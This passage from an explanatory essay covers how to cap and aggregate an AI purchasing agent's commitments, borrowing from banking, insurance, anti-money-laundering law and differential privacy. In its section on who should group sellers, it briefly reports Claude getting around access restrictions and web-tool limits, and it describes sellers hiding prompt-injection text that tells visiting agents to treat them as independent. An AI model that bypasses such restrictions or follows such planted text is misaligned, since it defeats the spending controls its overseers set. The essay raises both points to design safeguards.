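Caps per payee are not enough by themselves because, as the same document puts it, "a new payee brings a new budget". With ten payees and a cap of $2,000 each, the agent can spend $20,000. Adding an eleventh raises that to $22,000, although nobody has approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the permission also has an overall ceiling, on either the amount or the number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

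Bank regulators dealt with the same weakness, a company borrowing through ten subsidiaries, by checking whether the subsidiaries were connected. Dakota doesn't need that check because it limits the total.

| Scheme | Single payment | Payees | Period | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Maximum amount | One merchant | Until the allowance expires | None |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Amount range | Approved list | 24 hours to 30 days when the agent acts alone | Budget |
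| AP2 | Amount range | Approved list | Dates and frequency | Per mandate |
| Coinbase | Maximum amount | Approved list | Rolling window | Per currency |
| Dakota | Maximum amount | Approved list, with a cap for each | Day, week, month or lifetime | Across all payees |

None of the limits in the table links one payee to another. AP2 identifies a merchant by details such as its name and website, and Dakota uses a recipient's identifier or payment address. Two shops with the same owner therefore count as two payees, and the purchasing agent could commit $25,000 to each.

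Someone could add such a link, because AP2 accepts new kinds of condition as long as their designer specifies a unique name, the data format and the method of checking. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in, began work on common standards for agents' purchases, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Those standards could include a condition that treats connected sellers as one. To check it, a payment system would also need to know which sellers are connected, which would be harder than defining the format.

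### One cap on everything

The best alternative to testing whether counterparties are connected is to cap the agent's total commitments. This requires no ownership records and no judgement about whether one seller depends on another. A fraudster with 50 shell companies gains nothing by splitting an order among them, because every dollar counts towards the same total. The cap also covers links that nobody knows about.

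A cap on the total is the right tool for preventing an agent from taking on more obligations than the company can meet. The 20 equipment leases were unconnected, so no grouping rule would have added them together. But the total must count what the agent has signed for, not just what it has paid. The leases cost $40,000 in the first month but commit the company to $480,000. The total should also record when each amount falls due, because $480,000 due next week is harder to pay than the same amount spread over a year.

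A total cap is hard to set. Suppose the company normally has $400,000 of orders open at once, $10,000 with each of 40 sellers. A cap below $400,000 would interrupt ordinary business. At $100,000, the agent would have to ask permission from the eleventh order on, and a manager who gets 30 routine requests will probably stop reading them. But a $400,000 cap alone would let the agent commit the whole amount to a single seller, 16 times what the company was willing to have open with one party.

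Using both caps deals with much of this. If k sellers turn out to be one risk and nobody has noticed, the most the agent can have committed to them is the smaller of two amounts:

25,000 × k and 400,000.

Three connected sellers could together hold $75,000. With 16 or more, the total cap limits the amount to $400,000. The total cap is therefore a backstop for missed connections, and finding them can reduce what a connected group holds from as much as $400,000 to $25,000.

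The value of that benefit depends on how much the principal can afford to lose at once. A household that gives an agent $300 for groceries can survive losing all of it to one dishonest shop, so it has no reason to investigate who owns the shops. A company that could absorb a loss of $400,000 might reasonably skip the investigation too. If losing $100,000 would put the company in trouble, the total cap is too loose to protect it, and it has to rely on the cap per counterparty.

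The company must also apply the total limit to all its agents together. Five purchasing agents with separate limits of $400,000 could commit $2 million without any of them exceeding its limit. This is another form of Dakota's new-payee problem, because each new agent also adds a new budget.

Even a well-chosen cap on the total does not measure dependence or harm. The packaging supplier never has more than $5,000 of orders open, and reserving every refrigerated truck in the region costs $3,000. A cap low enough to catch either would stop the agent from buying anything else.

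## Which counterparties should count as one for an AI agent?

A cap per counterparty needs a rule for which sellers to count as one. Regulators wrote the two banking tests, control and economic dependence, for borrowers, so applying them to an agent's sellers is an inference.

Suppose the purchasing agent, with its cap of $25,000 per counterparty, pays in advance for three online services:

- $12,000 to S1, which plans delivery routes
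- $9,000 to S2, which handles customs forms and has the same owner as S1
- $8,000 to S3, which has a different owner but only resells S1's route planning under its own brand

The agent chose S3 as a backup in case S1 stopped working.

| What the agent checks | Totals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 12,000, 9,000 and 8,000 | All pass |
| Control only | S1 and S2: 21,000; S3: 8,000 | Both pass |
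| Dependence only | S1 and S3: 20,000; S2: 9,000 | Both pass |
| Control and dependence together | S1, S2 and S3: 29,000 | The agent must ask |

The agent needs both tests to find the problem. If the owner runs out of money, it will probably take cash out of S1 and S2, and once S1 stops working, S3 has nothing to sell. The agent has to trace the effects from the owner to S1 and then to S3, as a European bank would.

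If the order from S3 comes last, the agent will ask for permission to spend $8,000, which looks routine. The request should therefore list all three orders and explain how the sellers are linked.

### What the control test can catch

The control test works as well for a buyer worried that a seller will fail as it does for a bank. It also helps with a risk that banks seldom worry about, that one owner will gain power over the company. If the company refuses to pay a disputed bill from S1, the owner of both sellers could tell S2 to stop processing customs forms until the company pays. The owner could also raise both sellers' prices when their contracts end.

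A bank may count a subsidiary separately from its owner if the owner's creditors cannot reach the subsidiary's assets. This exception does not carry over to an AI agent, because the owner can set S2's prices even if the owner is financially sound and its creditors cannot reach S2's cash.

### How long can the company wait?

The dependence test fits sellers that rely on one supplier they could not replace in time. For a bank, "in time" means before the borrower has trouble repaying. A buyer also has to consider how long it can manage without the service.

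Suppose the company can plan its routes by hand for three days. If S3 could switch to another route planner in two days, it is a real backup that the company can count separately. If switching would take two weeks, the company should group S3 with S1. Another company that could plan by hand for a month might reasonably keep them apart even then. A shared database could record that S3 resells S1's service, but each buyer would have to decide whether to count them as one counterparty.

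The company might also get its $8,000 back from S3 even if S3 can no longer deliver, depending on how much of the money S3 has kept. *SYLVA* (2026) proposes a design for markets where AI agents sell their work, in which a registered reseller pays the original creator a royalty of 85%. A reseller on those terms would have little left for refunds.

Basel's test of whether half of a firm's receipts come from one partner is of little use here, because a buyer rarely sees a seller's accounts. The agent can more easily ask whose service the seller delivers and whether it could deliver without that supplier, but a reseller may lie. *SYLVA* describes middlemen who hide their link to the original provider, and concludes that stopping them completely would require providers to demand signed records of origin before selling in bulk. The paper is about resellers' mark-ups, but the same records would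 show a buyer which sellers depend on each other.

### When the sellers are agents too

More of an agent's counterparties are now agents themselves, and one person can run many of them. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), about 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, traced back to around 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 each.

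Some markets let anyone register an agent without approval from a central operator. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that such markets based on blockchains had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. When one party controls many identities, security researchers call them "Sybils". ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations, lists Sybils as a security risk.

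A borrower who wants to get around a bank's cap has to set up companies, which takes paperwork and money. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) estimates that creating a new instance of an AI model is millions of times easier than creating a corporate identity.

This weakens one of the banks' shortcuts, which is to investigate dependence only above a threshold. Basel sets that threshold at a fifth of the cap, which for the agent would be $5,000. If the agent investigated only sellers above that amount, a fraudster with 50 identities could take $4,900 through each, or $245,000 in total, without being investigated.

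A party can also escape a bad record by opening a new identity. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest party secretly ran several of the 12 sellers. Buyers rated sellers from 0 to 1. When one of the dishonest party's identities fell below 0.3, the party replaced it with a new one that had a rating of 0.8.

A better rating system makes ratings more expensive to manipulate. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by tracing payments back to sellers and buyers that the customer already has reason to trust, and tests this method on records of 66 million payments by agents. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method.

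Ratings help show whether a seller is honest, but not whether two sellers are one risk. S1 and S2 could both have perfect ratings from real customers and still have the same owner.

### Linking an agent to its owner

A buyer needs to know who controls each agent to apply the control test. Several proposals would make this possible, although their main aim is to hold someone responsible when an agent causes harm.

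*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates three things:

- **Identity binding** links an agent, or something it does, to a person or company whose identity someone has checked.
- **Certification** gives assurance about how the agent behaves.
- **An agent ID** holds information about one running agent, including its certificates.

Only the owner's identity is essential for grouping counterparties. A thousand unrelated shops might use the same sales software, and one owner might run ten shops on ten different programs. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that internet engineers have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running copy. A buyer doesn't need either of these to know which sellers have the same owner.

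*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving each agent a profile that includes an identifier for its owner. If the profiles of S1's and S2's agents showed the same owner, the purchasing agent could immediately add their orders together. However, the scheme favors identifiers that do not rely on a central provider. Unless someone checks who is behind each identifier, one person could create several owner identifiers as easily as several agents.

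Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable humans must own. Each A-corp would have a unique number and a secure digital certificate, which it would have to present whenever it made a contract. The AI in charge could give its subordinates tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. The other party would check that the token covered the deal.

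A buyer would then know that the seller's agent had authority to make the promise. The buyer could also count all agents acting for one A-corp as a single counterparty, however many copies there were, much as American bank rules count a company and its affiliates together.

The control test would still be necessary under the proposal. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage people from setting up an A-corp for every copy of an AI. But companies already set up subsidiaries despite such costs, and an owner would need only two A-corps to get around a $25,000 cap. The buyer would therefore still have to add up orders by owner.

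Identifying owners also reduces their privacy. Flanagan worries that services could combine what they know about a person's agents. The combined records might reveal that the person is ill or secretly looking for work. This matters most for people who buy through agents, but a sole trader who sells through several agents has similar reasons to want privacy.

A buyer can apply the control test without knowing the owner's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* stresses that an agent can be bound to a legal identity without making that identity public. A registry could give each buyer its own set of codes for owners. The purchasing agent would see the same code for S1 and S2 and so learn that they share an owner, which is all it needs to know. Another buyer would see a different code for that owner, so the two buyers could not match their records. None of these works proposes this for spending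 caps.

### What official bodies have done

These schemes are not yet ready for a company to rely on. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether they would work at scale, and Forkast (2026) reported that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026.

The most developed official work is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It covers how to identify agents, how an agent can prove its authority to act for someone, and how to trace its actions back to a human's approval. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received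 over 600 formal responses. The centre has since published a summary of the comments and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

The project concentrates on agents inside organisations, where the organisation can see and control them. Its first phase leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", a category that includes an unfamiliar seller's agent. The work should help a company keep track of its own purchasing agents, but it will not yet help those agents find out who owns S1.

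How much a buyer can learn about who owns a seller depends on where it trades. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, shared environments where several organisations have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. In a shared marketplace, the rules could require every seller to disclose its owner to the operator. Nobody can require this on the open internet, so a buyer needs a policy for sellers it cannot identify.

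### Too many questions or too much risk

If the agent groups too many sellers together, it asks the manager needless questions, but if it groups too few, a large part of the company's money may depend on one party without anyone's approval.

Grouping too many counterparties together usually causes fewer problems for an agent than for a bank. A bank that exceeds its limit must reduce its lending, while an agent only has to ask for approval. This is a reason to group an agent's sellers on weaker evidence than a bank would need.

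How weak depends on what a question costs. Let q be the chance that a suspected link is real, f the chance that the linked sellers fail while the orders are open, and H the extra harm of losing all the money at once instead of at different times. If a question costs c, and the manager would break up the orders if the link were real, asking is worthwhile when

q × f × H > c, or q > c / (f × H).

As with bank loans, a link between counterparties does not raise the average loss, so H covers only the extra harm. That harm might be the cost of an emergency loan.

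Suppose f is 1% and H is $20,000. If the question takes a few minutes of the manager's time, worth $15, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a real link is above 7.5%. If waiting for an answer would delay a shipment and cost $150, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 75%. An agent that buys overnight, when no manager is awake, may therefore need a different rule from one that buys during office hours.

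The formula treats each question separately, so it leaves out the risk that the questions together will overwhelm the manager. One danger Reid and colleagues list for systems with many agents is that human oversight "saturates" faster than people can intervene.

But many mistaken groupings never require the agent to ask a question. In the earlier example of a company with $10,000 of orders open at each of 40 sellers, wrongly grouping two sellers gives a total of $20,000, which is within the cap. Wrongly grouping three gives $30,000, which exceeds it, so the agent has to ask.

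The main danger is a test that is far too broad. If the agent grouped sellers just because they were in the same city, 30 of the 40 might form one group of $300,000, and every further order from any of them would need approval. For much the same reason, bank regulators don't group borrowers that share only a region.

### A fixed rule, a judgement or a presumption

A company could give the agent a fixed rule, such as "group sellers that have the same registered owner, and group a reseller with its supplier", or it could let someone judge each case. The bank rules suggest a middle course, which is to presume that two sellers are connected if there are certain signs of it, unless someone shows that they are separate.

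| Situation | Fixed rule | Case-by-case judgement | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers have the same registered owner | Group | Almost certainly group | Group |
| A reseller has a tested contract with a second supplier | Group | Probably separate | Group until the company accepts the evidence |
| Two sellers with different registered owners use the same bank account | Separate, because the rule does not mention bank accounts | Probably group | Group until the company accepts an explanation |

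The fixed rule is predictable and takes little computation, and a program can apply it without an AI model. But a dishonest seller who learns the rule can avoid it by registering a second shop in a cousin's name.

Judging each case can catch the cousin, but two similar cases may get different answers. It also lets sellers try to talk the agent into the answer they want, much as employees talked the shop agent in Anthropic's trial into discounts.

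For a company that makes large purchases, the presumption is the best of the three. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat two sellers as separate, and the company can add to the list of signs as it discovers new tricks. Each exception should have an end date, as most supervisors' approvals for banks do, because a reseller may drop its second supplier. A household with a $300 grocery budget can manage with the fixed rule, or with no grouping at all.

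### Should the agent do the grouping?

An agent seems well placed to group its own sellers, as banks group their own borrowers. The agent reads the sellers' terms, invoices and messages, so it may notice that S3's manual still has S1's logo on it. It can also compare all 780 pairs among 40 sellers before each order, which no manager would do.

However, the agent has the same conflict of interest as a bank. Its task is to get the supplies, and every connection it finds between counterparties may hold up an order. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. A company should therefore not assume that its agent will faithfully apply a rule that blocks its task.

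Sellers can also mislead the agent. S3 could claim on its website to be independent of S1, or hide text there that instructs visiting agents to treat S3 as a separate company. Hiding such instructions is a form of prompt injection, and Booth and colleagues ask for advice on how to prevent prompt injection and limit the damage.

*Agent Bazaar* gives some evidence of how well AI buyers cope with sellers that secretly share an owner. When one dishonest party ran 3 of the 12 sellers, it got less than 5% of the revenue. When it ran 9, it got 10% to 17%, depending on which of three models did the buying. This was far below its 75% share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the bad offers. In one test where it ran 6 sellers, instructing the buyers to compare listings and be suspicious of mismatches between price, description and reputation cut its share of the revenue by roughly 30%.

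Those models are several releases old, and current ones may do better. But recognising a common owner is harder than avoiding bad cars. Poor goods and falling ratings exposed the dishonest sellers, while S1 and S2 sell good services and show no such signs.

The way supervisors treat banks suggests a sensible division of the work. The agent may link two sellers whenever it suspects a connection, but only a person may remove the link. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, keeps the list of groups and adds up the orders. Someone who does not depend on the agent's purchases checks a sample of the sellers it has left ungrouped, because missed links would otherwise never be found.

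With this arrangement, a misled or careless agent can still miss a link, but it cannot dismiss one that the company already knows about. The company could also use a second AI model to look for links, as long as that model has no stake in completing the orders. However, both models may be misled if they read the same false statement on S3's website.

### One cap for all unidentified sellers

Some sellers will remain unidentified no matter who checks. When banks cannot trace investments, they assign them all to a single "unknown client". A company could similarly put every seller whose owner the agent cannot confirm under one shared cap.

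Suppose the shared cap is also $25,000, and the agent has a $6,000 order open with each of four unidentified sellers. A fifth $6,000 order would bring the total to $30,000, so the agent must ask for approval. The fraudster with 50 identities could now get at most $25,000 without approval, instead of $245,000, and creating more identities would not raise that limit.

A seller should leave the pool only after someone else, such as a marketplace or a company registry, has confirmed who owns it. A self-issued identifier should not be enough. This rule gives honest sellers a reason to identify themselves. Banks have to trace ownership themselves, but a seller can usually prove who owns it more easily than a buyer can find out.

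The pool need not prevent very small purchases. The 66 million payments that Ramji and colleagues studied were worth $6.1 million in total, or about 9 cents each. A $25,000 pool has room for more than 250,000 payments of that size at once.

A shared limit for unidentified shops has the same gap as the banks' version. A seller could take $25,000 of orders under its own name and another $25,000 through unidentified shops, for a total of $50,000. Lowering the shared limit to $5,000 would reduce that total to $30,000, but the agent would have to ask about unfamiliar sellers more often.

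The pool also needs a rule on when an order leaves it. The dishonest sellers in *Agent Bazaar* delivered cars, but worse ones than they had advertised. If orders left the pool on delivery, the same fraudster could keep selling the company bad goods under new names. The company could instead keep each order from an unidentified seller in the pool for at least 30 days, and longer if it disputes the quality. Without a manager's approval, the agent could then commit no more than $25,000 to such sellers in any 30 days.

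## Which shared resources and effects should count as one for an AI agent?

The agent reserved every refrigerated truck in the region from 60 unrelated hauliers, so a check on who owns the sellers would not have stopped it. The reservations added up because they served one purpose and used up one resource, the region's refrigerated trucks. A mistake that an agent repeats with many unrelated sellers can add up in the same way.

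To cover these cases, a company has to add up the agent's acts, whoever the counterparty is. It needs a rule for which acts to count together, and that rule is easiest to write when the acts draw on the same resource.

### Adding up draws on one resource

Differential privacy, a method that limits what published statistics reveal about individuals, has an exact rule for this. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the method in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). A hospital using it adds a small random number to its count of patients who smoke before publishing the count, so that a reader cannot tell with confidence whether any particular patient was in the data.

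The privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), measures how much a result can reveal. For every possible result,

P(result if the patient is in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result if the patient is not),

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. At ε = 0.1, a patient's presence in the data makes no result more than about 10.5% likelier.

Each new statistic reveals a little more, so the hospital sets a total budget for ε. Two rules determine how much of that budget a series of statistics uses.

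When the statistics use the same people's data, the losses add up to ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. This rule, called sequential composition, follows from the definition. If a patient's presence can make one result at most e^0.3 times as likely and another at most e^0.2 times as likely, it can make the pair at most e^0.3 × e^0.2 = e^0.5 times as likely.

When each statistic covers a separate set of patients, the total privacy loss is the largest single loss, because each patient's record affects only one result. McSherry set out this second rule, parallel composition, in *Privacy Integrated Queries* (2009).

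Suppose the hospital publishes two counts covering all its patients, smokers at ε = 0.3 and diabetics at ε = 0.2. It also publishes the number of falls in each of three wards, at ε = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The privacy losses from the first two counts add up to 0.5. If nobody stayed in more than one ward, the ward counts add only 0.4, the largest of the three, so the total is 0.9. Adding all five would have given 1.2. But if one patient had moved from the second ward to the third, that patient's loss would be 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1.

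Both rules come from one calculation. For each patient, the hospital adds up the losses from every statistic that includes that patient. It then compares the largest total with its budget.

A company can do the same for its agents, with a resource in place of the patient. For each resource, it adds up what all the agents draw and compares the total with what is available. Suppose three agents each stay within a limit of $20,000 and 80 hours of computing time a month.

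| | Main account | Marketing account | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging agent | $14,000 | – | – |
| Equipment agent | $18,000 | – | 70 hours |
| Marketing agent | – | $9,000 | 50 hours |
| Total | $32,000 | $9,000 | 120 hours |
| Available | $30,000 | $10,000 | 100 hours |

The main account is $2,000 short, and the agents have promised 20 hours of computing time that the company does not have. The equipment agent shares money with the packaging agent and computing time with the marketing agent, so it belongs in two groups, as the caterer did in the banking example.

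The rule that only the largest loss counts works in the hospital because a loss to a patient in one ward does not harm a patient in another. Similarly, if two agents spend from the accounts of two unrelated families, neither family needs to know about the other's spending. But both accounts in the table belong to one company. It can check them separately to find out whether a payment will bounce, but it has to add them to find out how much it could lose altogether, which is $41,000.

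Accounts that look separate may also share a reserve. If two agents each have $10,000 in their own account and can both draw on the same $5,000 overdraft, each sees $15,000 available, but together they can spend $25,000, not $30,000.

Resources also differ in whether they can be used again. The hospital cannot take back a published count, so its budget only shrinks. Money is similar once the company has spent it, but a processor is free again when a job ends. Two agents that each need 60 of a company's 100 processors can both work if one runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The company should therefore cap the number of processors in use at any moment and the total spent from a monthly budget.

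The arithmetic is simple enough to automate if a single ledger records every draw on the resource. It doesn't help when the commitments share nothing measurable.

### When do insurers count many losses as one?

Insurers have argued for decades about which losses count as one. A liability policy usually caps what the insurer pays for any one claim. It may also set a deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. How the cap and deductible apply depends on what counts as one claim, so policies contain aggregation clauses, which define when several claims count as one.

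Grouping helps the insurer when the policy has a limit and helps the customer when it has a deductible. English courts therefore favour neither a broad nor a narrow reading of these clauses. A company that caps its own agent is in a simpler position, because grouping more acts can only make the cap stricter.

The narrowest common wording covers losses arising out of one "event". *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* (Waksman, 2026), a judgment of the English Commercial Court, summarises the law. An event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way. To decide whether losses come from one event, a court considers how far they share a cause, place, time and the intentions of the people involved. The event must also have a significant causal link to each loss, though it need not be the only cause.

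The case concerned 174 losses from conferences, trade shows and sports events cancelled during the Covid pandemic. WRBC had insured the organisers and had bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, with a deductible of $1 million per event. Its reinsurers argued that each cancelled conference was an event. On that view, only 40 losses exceeded the deductible, and they owed about $37.5 million. WRBC argued that the events were the government restrictions in six American states and England, and claimed about $177 million. Waksman agreed with WRBC that "event" meant whatever had caused the cancellations. He then had to decide which restriction, if any, had caused each loss.

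Closeness in time does not settle whether there was one event or several. Waksman recounts that one judge treated official travel warnings issued over a period of six months or more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a single occurrence (courts treat "occurrence" as meaning much the same as "event"). Another judge found several occurrences in the British government's Covid measures of 16 to 26 March 2020, which spanned only ten days.

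Much wider wording covers losses with one "originating cause", which can be a continuing state of affairs or even something that failed to happen. Andrews (2022), in *Spire Healthcare Limited v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited*, applied this test to claims from about 750 former patients of Ian Paterson, a surgeon who operated without informed consent for about 14 years. He left tissue behind in some patients who needed a mastectomy, and operated on others who needed no surgery. The hospital company's policy paid up to £10 million for each original cause and £20 million overall. The trial judge had found two causes, one for each kind of patient. The Court of Appeal found one, the surgeon's disregard for his patients, so the insurer owed £10 million.

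Andrews limits even this test by ruling out causes so remote or coincidental that they give "no meaningful explanation for what has happened". She cites an earlier case about an architect's mistakes, in which the judge considered "poor initial design" too general to join claims about an unsafe structure with claims about details missing from the plans.

A test of whether the acts were "related" falls between the two. In *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (Toulson, 2017), the UK Supreme Court considered claims by 214 people who had invested in holiday resorts, some near Izmir in Turkey and others in Marrakech. A firm of solicitors was supposed to hold their money until they had enough security over the land, but released it too early. The developer failed, and the investors claimed over £10 million. Under the solicitors' insurance policy, which paid up to £3 million per claim, claims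 counted as one if they arose from similar acts "in a series of related matters or transactions".

Three courts gave that phrase three meanings:

- The trial judge required the investments to depend on each other. They did not, so each investor's claim had its own £3 million limit.
- The Court of Appeal required an "intrinsic" relationship between the investments, not just a shared link to some third factor.
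- The Supreme Court found the word "intrinsic" unhelpful and asked whether the investments fitted together in some real way.

The investors in each resort were paying for the same project and shared the same security, so on the facts before the court each resort's claims formed one group. The two resorts' claims stayed separate, although the developer's companies belonged to one corporate group and the legal scheme was nearly identical. Toulson called the similarity striking but not enough to combine them. The insurer would therefore have to pay up to £6 million, not the £3 million it had argued for.

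Some investors had moved their money from Izmir to Marrakech. Toulson suggested, without having heard argument on the point, that each of these investors' two claims would be related. That would not make the other investors' claims in one resort related to those in the other. This is sensible for the same reason that a bank counts the hospital company and the college as separate borrowers even though the caterer depends on both.

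### Three tests, one set of orders

To apply the tests to an agent, suppose a company is fitting out two kitchens. Its agent may commit $25,000 before it has to ask, and it routinely accepts terms that forbid cancellation. The agent places five orders with five unrelated sellers.

| Order | Date | Kitchen | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovens | 3 March | North | $9,000 |
| Fridges | 3 March | North | $8,000 |
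| Tiles | 12 March | North | $10,000 |
| Ovens | 3 April | South | $9,000 |
| Fridges | 3 April | South | $7,000 |

The total that the company compares with the cap depends on the test.

| Test | What joins the orders | Totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One decision to buy, on one day | $17,000, $10,000 and $16,000 | All pass |
| Related acts | The same kitchen | $27,000 and $16,000 | The agent must ask before ordering the tiles |
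| Originating cause | The agent's habit of accepting such terms | $43,000 | The agent must ask before the tiles and both later orders |

These are only plausible readings. Someone could argue that the real event was the company's decision to build the northern kitchen, which would put the tiles in the first group.

If the landlord of the northern site cancels the lease, the company is stuck with $27,000 of orders, whatever their dates. The event test would miss that total, and an agent could evade the test by spreading its orders over several days. The test of related acts gives the right total because it groups the three orders by the project they all serve.

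The originating-cause test gives the right figure if the concern is instead that the agent is bad at reading contracts. But that weakness affects everything the agent buys, so the company would be applying a $25,000 cap to all the agent's orders combined. The test makes more sense after someone has discovered a flaw, as a way to find every open order the flaw may have affected.

Insurers apply their tests after the losses, when lawyers can reconstruct what happened. A company has to apply its cap before its agent places the next order, so it needs a record of each order's purpose, made when the agent places the order.

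### What links two transactions in money-laundering law

In the EU, anti-money-laundering law generally requires businesses such as banks, notaries and estate agents to check who a one-off customer is when a transaction reaches €10,000. A criminal could avoid the check by splitting €30,000 into four payments of €7,500, so businesses must add linked transactions together, even when they don't yet know of any harm.

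The EU regulation defines linked transactions as two or more with an identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or with other relevant characteristics, "over a specific period". AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, lists what a business must consider when it applies this definition:

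- **Who is involved.** The same person makes or receives the payments, or the customers are relatives, business partners, companies with the same parent or people acting in concert.
- **How they pay.** The payments come from the same internet address, device or location, or go through the same intermediary.
- **What the payments are for.** They relate to the same invoice, booking or order, including payments in instalments.
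- **How they fit together.** They form a series, move money in a circle or happen in step with each other, or one can't be completed until another has been.

Some of these signs concern the parties, but only as evidence about the payments. If two brothers each change money for their own holidays, their transactions may be unconnected despite the family tie. Two strangers who walk into an exchange office together and whisper about amounts may be splitting one sum. Under the draft, meeting a criterion does not automatically link two transactions, and transactions can be linked without meeting any.

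For most businesses the period is a "short timeframe" that depends on their size, risks and type of business. Money-transfer firms, currency exchanges and some crypto services must consider a rolling month, which can span two calendar months. If a customer wires €600 on 30 June and €600 on 2 July through a money-transfer firm, the firm should consider the transfers together. Their total of €1,200 is above the lower threshold of €1,000 for such transfers, but if the firm counted by calendar month, each month's total would be only €600.

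For most of the signs in the draft, a business needs to use only information that it already has or that other laws require it to have. That includes what a shop assistant notices, but the business does not have to question customers just to find links.

Banks and other firms have objected to the list. AFME (2026), a trade body for wholesale financial markets, argued that "the same digital infrastructure" could cover two customers who use the same banking app, and so link far too many transactions. According to ABBL's *Public Consultation on draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), a response from Luxembourg's bankers' association, some firms wanted a link only where there was a demonstrable economic or operational connection, such as coordinated activity or the same underlying assets. The European Banking Federation, commenting on the draft as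 a whole, also wants the criteria to be signs of risk, not automatic triggers (EBF, 2026).

The draft already meets that last request, since no criterion is decisive. AFME's objection is stronger, especially for AI agents. Thousands of unrelated agents may run in one data centre and share a model, a payment provider and a block of internet addresses. A shared device suggests that people know each other, but for agents it may show only that their owners chose the same cloud company.

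The draft would apply to most businesses from 10 July 2027. The consultation has closed, but AMLA's *Consultation on the draft RTS on criteria for identifying business relationships* (2026) lists the results as still to come, so the criteria may change.

A company could adapt the better criteria for its own agents by linking orders that follow from one instruction, serve one project or are useless without each other. It would also link orders by agents that exchanged messages about them beforehand. It can find these links more easily than a currency exchange can, because software can attach the number of the original instruction to every order. If a coordinating agent tells five others to reserve 12 trucks each, all 60 reservations carry the same number.

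The company should count each of an agent's commitments for as long as it lasts, rather than over a fixed month, because commitments vary in length. Suppose the company wants to know about any plan that ties up more than ten trucks. An agent that takes a truck on a year's lease every four days signs at most eight leases in any 30 days, but after about eight months it will hold all 60 trucks.

### Do agents built on one model make the same mistakes?

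Orders can also go wrong together when no plan connects them, because the agents that placed them reason in similar ways. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on two sets of test questions and a job-applicant screening task. On one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

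Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more mistakes in common. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), using another measure of similarity, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

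Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and answering test questions differs from buying supplies. Better models also make fewer mistakes, but the trend is still a reason to doubt that the remaining mistakes are independent.

Suppose a forged price list has a 2% chance of fooling each of a company's five agents, and each agent it fools would commit $25,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that it fools all five is about three in a billion. If the agents are copies that read the list the same way, that chance is 2%, and the company could lose $125,000 at once. As with linked borrowers, the average loss is the same in both cases, at $2,500.

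Andrews discusses an earlier insurance case, *Cox v Bankside* (1995), in which three underwriters had all written bad business under the same misunderstanding. The judge thought that one person's misunderstanding could be the single originating cause of many negligent acts, but that the same misunderstanding held by three people was three causes.

Five copies of a model seem closer to one person than to three underwriters. Each underwriter reached the misunderstanding separately, while the copies got theirs from the same training. Two models from different companies look more like the underwriters, but the research on correlated errors weakens that comparison, since the two models' mistakes may coincide far more often than they would by chance.

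Insurers worry about this kind of loss. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

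When a company sets caps for the AI agents it wants to use, it has to make a decision similar to an insurer's when it decides how many claims one faulty model has caused. The insurer can avoid that decision by excluding AI altogether.

The cap on total commitments should already cover all the company's agents, whichever model they run on. The harder choice is whether to add a second, tighter cap for agents that share a model. If most of the agents share one model, the second cap would just be a tighter total cap, and it would hold up orders that no shared mistake could plausibly affect.

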